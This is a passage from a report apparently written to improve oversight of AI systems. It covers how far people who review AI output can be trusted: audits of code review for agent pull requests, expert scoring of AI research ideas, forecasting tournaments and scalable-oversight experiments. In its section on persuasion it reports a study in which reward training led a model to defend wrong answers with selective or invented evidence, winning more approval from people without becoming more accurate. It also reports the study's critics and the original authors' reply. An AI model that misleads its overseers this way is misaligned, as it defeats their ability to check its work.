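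An auditor of human reviewers could use the same method. A reviewer who works with a company's busiest team will tend to approve changes that get more follow-up fixes. If those changes also get more follow-up features, by a similar margin, the reviewer is probably not to blame for the extra fixes.

The company's revert data are less informative because He and colleagues measured the share of pull requests that were reverts, not the share of AI-written changes that someone later undid. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, but it would also fall if the number of reverts stayed constant while the number of other pull requests grew.

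### Quality warnings in merged bug fixes

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, used SonarQube, a static analyser, to check 1,210 merged bug fixes by coding agents in Python projects. They ran it on each project's code just before and after the merge and counted the new warnings. Of these fixes, 190 (16%) introduced at least one new warning.

Most of the 1,190 warnings concerned code that might be hard to maintain. The most common warning was for text repeated in several places instead of being stored once. Only 48 warnings were for likely bugs, but SonarQube gave 41 of those its highest severity rating. Nearly half of the likely bugs were calls that passed a function the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a Python program. A single pull request accounted for 233 of the warnings, so averages per change can be misleading.

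Cynthia and colleagues conclude that being merged is not a reliable sign of quality. Maintainers did merge supposed bug fixes that apparently contained new bugs, so approval doesn't guarantee that code is sound. But 84% of the merged fixes added no warnings, and the study has no rejected changes for comparison. If 40% of rejected fixes would have added a warning, maintainers were filtering out much of the worse code, whereas a rate of 16%, the same as for merged fixes, would mean their decisions were unrelated to the warnings.

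The study has no human-written fixes for comparison either. Kraishan does compare agents with people, by searching for patterns that suggest security weaknesses, such as a password written into the code. The search found at least one such pattern in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Such searches need careful checking. An early version of this one counted ordinary lines that load other files as a security weakness, which inflated that category's count about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it.

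### Whether anyone read the code

These studies can measure human judgment only if a person judged the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) identified 281 agent pull requests on which only bots had left review comments, and projects merged 127 of them. A maintainer can read a change without commenting, however.

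A comment from a person's account doesn't prove that the person read the code either. In crewAI, one of the projects that *Merged, Not Measured* examined, 162 of 283 agent pull requests had only one outside comment. Each of these comments came from a maintainer's account and stated that a crew of AI agents had written the review.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes the same problem with approvals at a financial software startup. Over two weeks in October 2026, the company merged 263 changes into its main product, each with an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an AI agent using the technical lead's account. Manji, the technical lead, had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

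Two engineers approved the other 192 changes. Manji asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they had read and understood every changed line. One answered 3 and the other 4. The engineer who answered 3 relies on AI reviewers to read the code line by line, then checks their findings and decides.

If 4.5% of merged changes later need a fix, a reviewer who approved those same changes without reading them would appear to have been right 95.5% of the time. An audit therefore needs to record both the verdict and what the reviewer did, such as whether they opened the changed files or ran the code.

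Human reviewers also had more to review at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
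| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reverts did not grow as a share of all pull requests, and AI-written changes did not clearly have more follow-up fixes once the placebo check allowed for busier authors. Perhaps human reviews had caught few faults before they were skipped, or the AI reviewers caught those faults instead. More faults may also have got through without these crude measures detecting them. The company could find out by randomly selecting some changes for full human review and comparing their later faults with those of the rest.

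### Following up rejected code

Selective outcomes are a severe problem in code review. Users never run a rejected patch, so it cannot cause a complaint, a fix or a revert.

It is often unclear whether a rejection reflects a judgment about the code. Of the 480 rejected speed-up patches in *Merged, Not Measured*, 61% had no stated reason, and 37% were closed within a day without any comment. Devin closed 37 of its own pull requests after a week without activity. Projects that had accepted at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests merged 33% of the speed-up patches, while those that had accepted over 90% merged 84%.

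Occasionally someone submits the same change again. In crewAI, Devin proposed deleting two lines that it said duplicated information sent to a language model. Nobody approved the deletion, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days. Four weeks later a human developer proposed the same deletion, and the project merged it within 14 minutes.

Researchers can also measure an outcome for rejected code by running it. GitHub, which hosts these projects, keeps the final version of a pull request even after its author deletes the working copy. *Merged, Not Measured* sampled 30 rejected patches whose authors had reported a measured improvement, such as a shorter running time. Seven could not run because they needed a live database or a very large build. An AI agent ran each of the other 23 and the code it would have replaced on the same task, without being told that maintainers had rejected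 the patches. Six achieved at least half of the claimed improvement, four achieved a smaller improvement, and 13 showed no improvement or made things worse.

Of the 30 merged patches that the researchers re-ran, 18 delivered their improvement. The researchers warn against comparing this result with the one for rejected patches, so it does not establish that maintainers can recognise patches that work. They chose the rejected patches for their reported measurements, and the merged ones because they included a change to the tests and were easy to run. They ran the rejected patches three times, mostly on tasks that the AI agent had devised, and the merged ones 12 times at each of three sizes. They also defined success differently for the two groups.

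For a fair comparison, researchers would draw merged and rejected changes at random from the same projects, leaving out those closed for reasons unrelated to the code. They would rebuild each project as it stood on the day of the decision and run the same tests on both groups. As in any outcome audit, they would choose the tests in advance, hide the reviewers' decisions from whoever ran the tests, and count changes that failed to run as unresolved. They should also test the first submitted version of each merged change, because the final version may include corrections a reviewer requested.

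Such tests can reveal faults and measure speed, but they cannot show whether users would have complained or whether the next programmer would have struggled with the code. To learn that, a project would have to merge a random sample of the changes its reviewers had narrowly rejected. Few teams would do this with payment software, but some might for minor features they could easily switch off.

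## Experts' scores of AI research ideas before and after the work

Unlike a code reviewer, who can run a patch before approving it, someone choosing which research ideas to fund usually has only a written plan and may need months to find out whether it works. Across two Stanford University studies, experts scored research ideas, some written by people and some by an AI system, both as plans and as finished projects.

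### Scoring the plans

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 natural language processing researchers to propose new ways of prompting language models. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same seven topics, which included reducing bias and improving factual accuracy. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide their source. In a small test, experts could not tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones.

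Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the ideas, with two to four reviewers for each. They gave scores from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This difference was statistically significant whether each data point was a review, an idea or a reviewer. A second set of AI ideas, which a member of the study team had picked by hand from the agent's output, averaged 5.81 for novelty.

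The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split them into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half's scores agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 71.9% for reviewers of finished papers at a large AI conference.

The spread of the scores also suggests that they were unreliable. Individual overall scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8. If reviewers of the same idea had agreed no more than reviewers of different ideas, averaging would have reduced this to about 1.19. The averages actually had a standard deviation of about 1.25, which implies a reliability of about 0.2. By the attenuation formula, average scores this unreliable should not correlate with any outcome at more than about 0.45.

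### Carrying out the ideas

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from them, without knowing whether it came from a human or an AI. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know the source either, scored the papers and code, with four or five assigned to each project.

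| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 (p = .025) |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 (p = .001) |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 (p = .003) |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 (p = .004) |

Experts scored the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the work, but lower on all four afterward. There is good support for the finding that the AI ideas' scores fell more, but not for the finding that they ended up lower. When Si and colleagues treated each of the 181 reviews as a separate data point, the human ideas scored significantly higher after the work on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, and with one data point per project, none of the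 final differences was significant.

Neither group did very well. Reviewers' effectiveness scores averaged between 3 and 5 in both groups, where 3 meant that a method was mostly on par with existing ones and 5 meant mixed results.

### Whether the first score predicted the second

The correlation between ideas' scores before and after the work is closer to an outcome audit than the change in average score is. A fall in the average does not show whether reviewers could tell the better ideas from the worse ones, since every idea could lose two points and keep its rank.

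| | AI ideas (24) | Human ideas (19) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

None of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. Even the −0.32, which would mean that the AI ideas reviewers found more exciting tended to turn out less exciting, could easily be chance with 24 ideas. Combining the two groups gives a correlation of about 0.02 for the overall score (plausible range −0.30 to 0.33) and about 0.11 for effectiveness (−0.21 to 0.41).

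The study therefore rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. Since the first scores were so unreliable, a larger panel might have predicted the results somewhat better. But using these reviewers' scores to choose among the 43 ideas would probably have worked little better than choosing at random.

### Why the AI ideas fell further

The simplest explanation is that many AI ideas sounded good but did not work. In the first round, reviewers often had to assume the experiments would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". In the second round they could see the results, and one noted that another AI method was hardly better than simply prompting the model to show empathy. Reviewers also began to mention missing comparisons with existing methods and the large amount of computing some methods needed, which they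 had almost entirely overlooked in the plans.

The people who carried out the ideas could also have weakened them. Si and colleagues allowed changes to the experiments but not to the central method. The AI ideas underwent an average of 3.1 changes and the human ideas 2.9, and reviewers rated the two groups as almost equally faithful to the original plans (6.42 and 6.48 out of 10). For six AI ideas and no human ones, the researchers replaced evaluation by people, often experts or native speakers, with automatic evaluation to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas made no real difference to the results.

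Different reviewers scored the ideas in the two rounds, and the second group may have been stricter. That could explain why even the human ideas lost 0.63 points overall, but it cannot easily explain why the AI ideas fell further, because the same pool of reviewers scored both kinds without knowing which was which.

However, the design does not rule out luck in the initial scores. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had scored unusually well beforehand, averaging 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 and 5.57 for the two full sets of AI ideas in the first study. The human ideas they carried out averaged 4.83, slightly below the 5.10 for all human ideas. Because the scores are so unreliable, most of these gaps between the chosen ideas and their full groups were probably luck, and would disappear if new reviewers scored the same plans. If the chosen ideas had been typical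 of their groups, the AI ideas would have lost about 1.1 points more than the human ideas on effectiveness, instead of 1.83.

The length of the plans may also have affected the scores. The AI plans averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. If reviewers favoured longer plans, as readers in the forecasting tournaments favoured longer rationales, the AI ideas would have lost that advantage once the researchers had written up every project as a short paper. The researchers also spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours on average, compared with 113), perhaps because those ideas needed less work or because the researchers put less effort into them.

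### When the outcome is another opinion

The second score is better informed than the first, but it is still an opinion. Whether an idea is new does not depend on whether it works, yet the AI ideas' novelty scores fell by a full point. Changes in an idea's novelty score correlated at 0.81 with changes in its overall score. Reviewers may have marked down the novelty of ideas because the results disappointed them, which would be a form of outcome bias.

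They may also have recognised earlier work that the first reviewers missed. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for similarities between 50 AI-written research documents and existing work. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased earlier methods or borrowed heavily from them. Reviewers who are not searching for overlap may therefore score novelty too high.

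Reviewers who score ideas before the work can seem more accurate than they are if they share tastes with the reviewers who score them afterward, as can physicians graded by other physicians. Shared tastes cannot explain the near-zero correlations in the Stanford study, because they would have raised those correlations.

Early and late judgments agree much better when the question is whether a study's method is sound. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, extracted research plans from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, and removed the results. Twelve researchers judged 327 of these plans, one researcher per plan. The conference's reviewers had already scored the soundness of the full papers. The published figures imply the following table:

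| | Reviewers of the full paper: sound | Reviewers of the full paper: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan judged sound | 69 | 17 | 86 |
| Plan judged unsound | 50 | 191 | 241 |
| Total | 119 | 208 | 327 |

If the reviewers of the full papers were right, the researchers who saw only the plans had a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 92%. The correlation between the two sets of verdicts is 0.54. This probably overstates the agreement for papers in general, because Ho and colleagues used only papers whose reviewers largely agreed and had given clearly high or low scores. The task is also easier than predicting whether a sensible new method will beat the old one, because a missing comparison or an unsuitable measure is already visible in the plan.

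### Guessing which idea will win

Other studies use measured results instead of opinions. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from published AI papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards. They counted the method that won on more of the paper's benchmarks as the better one.

Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs of ideas on topics they knew. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on each judgment. Their majority verdict was right for 48.9% of pairs, no better than chance. Counting only the most accurate researcher on each topic raises this to 60.0%, but that figure is inflated because Wen and colleagues chose those researchers by their results on the same pairs. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search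 the literature. It was right for 64.4% of pairs.

With 45 pairs, the majority's true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%. The pairs were also harder than average, since the trained model got 77% right on the full test set. So the experts may have some skill that didn't show up in such a small and difficult test.

Individual researchers agreed with the majority verdict 75.1% of the time. This figure overstates their consensus because each researcher's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people voting by coin toss would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

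Even high agreement among the experts would not have shown that their scores were accurate. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had 15 practitioners guess which of two versions of a web page had won a real trial with customers. The paper comes from a company that sells such predictions. The practitioners agreed with one another fairly well (kappa 0.53), but their agreement with the actual results was about zero, apparently because they shared mistaken beliefs about what customers like.

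Experts do better when the material contains more clues. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) describes *BrainBench*, a test in which 171 neuroscience experts chose between a study's real abstract and a version with altered results. They chose correctly 63.4% of the time, while language models averaged 81.4%. The task is easier than comparing two plans because the rest of the abstract can help show which result fits.

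### Knowing which results are predictable

An expert who is usually wrong can still be a useful overseer if they know when they are likely to be right. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts to predict the results of recent physics, chemistry and biology experiments in their own specialties. The experts got only about 20% right, though many questions required a number or a written answer, so guessing would rarely have succeeded.

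The experts also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable. Their overall accuracy was 20%, so at most about a fifth of the questions can have received the highest rating. An organisation could rely on experts' predictions for the questions with the highest rating and run experiments for the rest.

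The reviewers in the first Stanford study also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Researchers could check whether the more confident reviewers' scores matched the later results better than the less confident reviewers' scores did, though with 43 projects only a large difference would be detectable.

### A proper outcome audit of research ideas

The AI ideas in the Stanford studies came from a 2024 model, so the larger fall in their scores may not apply to current AI systems. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 24 experts and 20 AI models chose experiments for AI research problems, and a separate AI agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the results of the best human attempts in less than half the computing time. The weak link between reviewers' first and second scores is a finding about people, so better AI models do not make it out of date.

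Wen and colleagues determined whether each of 33 ideas from the Stanford projects had beaten an existing method, which is part of the work needed to audit those reviewers against measured results. Their trained model predicted 63.6% of these results correctly, which is consistent with guessing. Nobody appears to have compared the results with the first reviewers' scores for expected effectiveness. With 33 ideas, this comparison would reliably detect a correlation only if it were about 0.47 or higher, which is about the highest that such noisy scores could reach.

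Detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take about 194 ideas. People would need about 20,000 hours to carry them out, at 103 hours each. AI agents could make this practical. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that can implement hundreds of AI-written ideas and run their experiments in parallel. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had an AI agent attempt all 415 experiments that six models had proposed, including those the models ranked last.

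In Kanke's study, each model also set a threshold for success before its experiment ran. Human experts could predict whether such experiments would meet their thresholds, and auditors could score their predictions against the measurements. Three AI models judged the value of the experiments, but an audit of human experts should not use those judgments as outcomes, because they are opinions too.

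## When a measured record applies to questions that never resolve

An experiment can settle whether a research idea works, but overseers also judge answers that no experiment or later event will settle. Suppose an engineer has to approve an AI system's written argument that a chemical plant's new control software is safe. An explosion could show that the argument was wrong, but a few years without an accident would not show that it was right, because the plant may have been lucky. If the claimed chance of a serious accident is below 1 in 1,000 per year, ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 accident-free years, added up across all plants using the software.

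Advice on a unique decision raises a different problem, because nobody can observe the result of the alternative. If the owners of a family firm follow an AI system's advice to sell it, they see what happens after the sale but not what would have happened if they had kept it. Similarly, nobody can observe whether a government's sanctions prevented a war.

A forecast about the next century will resolve too late to help anyone who has to act on it now, if it resolves at all. Open Philanthropy, a funder that has studied old long-range forecasts, notes that many are too vague to score. Precise forecasts can also become impossible to check, for instance if a government agency stops reliably measuring the quantity they predict.

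### What the inference assumes

An organisation that faces such questions may want to rely on people who did well in an outcome audit. It would be reasoning that someone who separates right answers from wrong ones on questions that resolve will do about as well on questions that don't. This inference has four premises:

- Both sets of questions draw on the same skill.
- The features that mislead the overseer are the same in both.
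- The AI system gives a similar share of correct answers in both.
- Developers have not shaped the answers to please the judge more in one set than in the other.

The premises about skill, misleading features and shaping are all reasons to expect the overseer's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. Even if they do, how far to trust an approval also depends on the share of correct answers.

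### Whether the skill carries over

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out why they disagreed about experts and found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied how professionals such as fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably accompany what is true or what will happen. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

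Some nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. They could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, and the tests then gave them feedback. An engineer who reviews safety arguments gets no such feedback. There may well be signs that distinguish sound arguments from unsound ones, but the engineer cannot learn them from experience without finding out which arguments were sound. Questions that never resolve may therefore have reliable cues, but they cannot provide the feedback.

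Skill in one task does not guarantee skill in a similar one. Auditors can be expert at checking accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein consider such uneven expertise the rule. It can also make experts overconfident. An intelligence analyst who gains confidence from plentiful feedback on short-term judgments may feel equally confident about long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. A good score in an outcome audit could likewise make an overseer overconfident about questions that never resolve.

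Overseers' confidence would not reliably show where their skill ends. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is rather than on its quality. The experts in the SciPredict study did know which experimental results they could predict, but the researchers could establish this only because the results were available.

One reply is that these conditions apply to intuition, which works by recognising familiar patterns. Overseers can also reason through an answer step by step, using knowledge they gained elsewhere. A structural engineer can notice that the calculations for a bridge leave out the wind, even if nobody will ever build it.

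Some evidence suggests that domain knowledge helps even when feedback takes decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored judgments that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the researchers call the specialists' success on nuclear weapons the surprise finding. It suggests that Kahneman and Klein, who drew on Tetlock's earlier work, went too far in calling long-term political forecasting impossible. But it would have been hard to say in advance which of the two topics specialists would predict better than generalists.

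Knowledge probably carries over best when the mistake is visible in the answer. In the studies of research ideas, experts who read only a plan agreed fairly well with later reviewers about whether its method was sound, but experts who had to guess which of two methods would perform better did no better than chance. An overseer who is good at finding gaps in arguments may therefore be useful on questions that never resolve. But people also overlook visible mistakes. In a study cited by Casper and colleagues, evaluators with unlimited time to check AI-written summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors.

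### Whether the same features mislead

An overseer's sensitivity and specificity depend on the answers as well as on the overseer. Suppose an overseer approves every answer that cites detailed sources and rejects the rest. On questions that resolve, 85% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones cite such sources, so the overseer has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 50%. Suppose that on questions that never resolve, 85% of correct answers still cite detailed sources, but 85% of wrong ones do too. The same rule then has a specificity of 15%, and an approval carries no information about whether the answer is correct.

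The forecasting tournaments show something similar on a smaller scale. The readers studied by Karvetski and colleagues had similar preferences in both tournaments, but their ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts much better in Team Dynamics than in ACE. An auditor who had seen the results of only one tournament would have misjudged how well the readers' ratings predicted accuracy in the other.

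Overseers have some chance to correct their habits on questions that resolve. A manager who approves several confident warnings about late deliveries and then sees the parts arrive on time may learn to discount confidence. Without seeing outcomes, the manager could keep favouring confident answers for an entire career.

### Whether the share of correct answers is similar

The overseer from the 1,000-answer example approves 85% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If their skill carries over in full to questions that never resolve, those rates will stay the same.

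| Share of all answers that are correct | Share the overseer approves | Share of approved answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 87% |
| 50% | 68% | 63% |
| 20% | 57% | 30% |

If only a fifth of the answers are correct, most of the answers this overseer approves are wrong. The overseer approves 85% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, so an approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a fixed factor of 1.7 (85% divided by 50%). Odds of 4 to 1 become 6.8 to 1 (87%), while odds of 1 to 4 become only 1.7 to 4 (about 30%). For 87% of approved answers to be right when a fifth of all answers are correct, the overseer would have to reject about 97% of the wrong ones instead of 50%.

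Answers to questions that never resolve are probably correct less often, partly because some of these questions concern the distant future, which is harder to predict. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a finding by Fye and colleagues that about 38% to 39% of technology forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those for 11 years or more. If the overseer in the example had judged those forecasts, about half of the approved short-range ones would have been right, compared with 22% of the long-range ones. People made these forecasts, so the figures are not estimates for AI systems. Another reason is that developers can test and improve an AI system on questions that resolve, which should raise its accuracy on those questions in particular.

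The approval rate gives a rough indication of whether the share has changed. If the overseer's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same,

share of correct answers = (share approved − 0.50) / 0.35

where 0.50 is the share of wrong answers that the overseer approves, and 0.35 is the difference between that and the 85% of correct answers approved. An overseer who approved 78% of answers on resolved questions and only 57% on the others would therefore be dealing with a much less accurate set. The estimate is imprecise, however. With 200 answers and an approval rate of 57%, the share of correct answers could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 40%. The formula also fails if wrong answers have become more convincing.

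### Whether training has made answers more persuasive

When developers reward an AI system for winning people's approval, they can make it more convincing without making it more accurate. One example comes from the study by Wen and colleagues, in which students judged a model's programs from before and after such training. In the same study, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story. The model chose between two options and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models, one based on ratings of similar answers and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot replies.

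| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. After training, the model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments.

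In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in this experiment. The training program had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story. So the model being trained could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model had no good way to favour right answers over persuasive ones.

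Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, this time giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and prompted it to reason step by step. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human judgments or test the other reward model. They found that about 30% of the programming problems had been cut short too, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in that part of the study.

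*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, was published with a reply in which the original researchers defend withholding the story from the reward model. They argue that real judges with limited time cannot check every answer against a long text. Critics can fairly respond that the original paper should have disclosed that the story was withheld, and that a model rarely given the relevant passage is a poor test of normal training. Chandna and colleagues still accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They doubt that the experiment shows how large the effect is in ordinary training.

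The corrected experiment is at least as worrying as the original for questions that never resolve. Training improved accuracy when the reward model had the text that settled the question, but barely improved it otherwise. No such text exists for a safety argument or a forecast about the next century. A developer can still reward good evidence and careful reasoning, but people or other models have to judge what counts as good.

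*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of style in research papers, reviews earlier findings that raters and reward models favour long replies, lists, bold text and agreement with the user's views. Training on preferences makes replies longer, and much of its measured benefit comes from length. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) tested whether a model trained on feedback from a simulated audience would also appeal to real people. In 925 comparisons of product descriptions, people chose the trained model's version 56.2% of the time. This modest advantage shows that training can make a model more persuasive to people who had no part in it.

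On questions that resolve, developers can reward answers that turn out to be right, which counters the tendency to write answers that please the judge. On other questions they have to rely more on the judge's approval, so that tendency is likely to be stronger.

Suppose this raised the share of wrong answers that the overseer in the example approves by 24 points, from 50% to 74%, as happened with the question-answering model. If a fifth of all answers were correct, only 22% of the approved ones would be correct. The overseer would approve 76% of all answers, almost the same as the 78% on questions that resolve, so the problem would not show up in the approval rate.

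### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting offers a partial test of whether we can use someone's short-term record to decide how much to trust their long-term judgments. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Some questions would resolve within about two years, while others were about human extinction by 2100.

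The two groups disagreed about the long term. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the institute reported that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. Few participants changed their minds during months of discussion, despite payments for persuasive arguments. If the more accurate short-term forecasters had tended to favour one side, their record might have been a reason to prefer that side.

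By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute made this comparison in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters were also about equally accurate.

This does not show that short-term skill is useless for long-term forecasting. The institute could test only whether accurate forecasters shared a particular view, and nobody will know for decades whose long-term forecasts were right. With 169 people, the data could also easily miss a true correlation of about 0.1, and scores based on 38 questions depend a good deal on luck.

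The short-term results could not settle the dispute for another reason. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that people who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long term. If two people expect much the same from AI by 2024 and disagree only about 2100, no event before 2024 can favour either of them. Karger and colleagues suggest that people may become freer to look for evidence that confirms their views as the risk of an embarrassing result falls.

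The choice of resolved questions matters too. On four measures of AI progress, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. Someone who considers these the most relevant questions could count them in favour of the experts' greater concern about AI. But experts were further off on the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was $7.50 per kilogram. Their median forecast was $3.50, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. To decide which result matters more, one already needs a view about which forecasting skills carry over to the unresolved questions.

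A good short-term record can also come from a habit that fails in the long term. Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat a simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always expects things to stay the same will look accurate over two years, but that record is no evidence that they would recognise the start of a catastrophe.

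The participants also predicted one another's forecasts, and these predictions could be scored without waiting for the outcomes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who predicted others' forecasts best put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the fifth who did so worst. One possible reason is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Most participants gave low estimates, so someone with a low estimate would predict the others well without being any more likely to be right. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about the possibility of conscious computers, only four of about 50 correlations between skill at predicting others and people's other answers were significant, when chance alone would produce two or three.

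The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Those results will show whether people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over eight. This is a more direct test of transfer, though eight years is still far shorter than a century.

### Good records and poor ones

A poor record on questions that resolve is usually strong evidence against trusting an overseer on questions that don't. Conditions for good judgment tend to be worse when there are no outcomes, because overseers get no feedback, correct answers may be rarer and developers have less to reward besides approval. The programmers who recognised only 49% of incorrect assertions were judging short functions they could work through line by line. They would probably not do better with a long argument about the safety of an entire system.

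A good record on resolved questions is weaker evidence than a poor one, because it may depend on advantages that are missing when questions never resolve. Suppose an organisation thinks there is a 50% chance that an overseer judges unresolved questions well. Suppose also that 90% of overseers who judge them well would have a good record on resolved questions, but so would 60% of those who don't, because they have learned skills that do not carry over. A good record would then raise the chance from 50% to 60%, while a poor one would lower it to 20%.

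A poor record can also mislead. If an audit covers few cases, bad luck may look like lack of skill, and someone who forecasts elections badly may still be excellent at finding gaps in a proof. A record, good or poor, matters only if the resolved questions are relevant to the unresolved ones.

Auditors can make the inference safer by choosing resolvable questions on the same subject as the unresolvable ones, answered by the same AI system, and leaving out any on which its developers trained it to match the outcomes. They can also mix the two kinds of question without telling the overseer which are which, so that the overseer can't take more care with the answers that will be checked. When they report the results, they can give the expected share of correct approvals for several possible base rates instead of only the one they measured.

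## Checks on overseers that need no outcome

Even well-chosen resolvable questions give only indirect evidence about how someone will judge a plant's safety argument or a forecast for 2100. Researchers have devised other checks that auditors can score immediately. Some use questions that specialists can already answer, while others look for contradictions in one person's answers or compare the answers of several people.

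### Withholding answers that specialists know

Auditors can give people questions that only specialists can settle, which puts them in the position of an overseer who cannot look up the truth. In *sandwiching*, proposed in 2021, researchers choose a task at which an AI system is better than non-specialists but worse than specialists. The non-specialists use the system however they like until they trust their answers. The specialists wait until then to reveal how often those answers were right.

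Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of specialists. People chatted with an unreliable language model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which people had five minutes to consult.

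| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Expert performance, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

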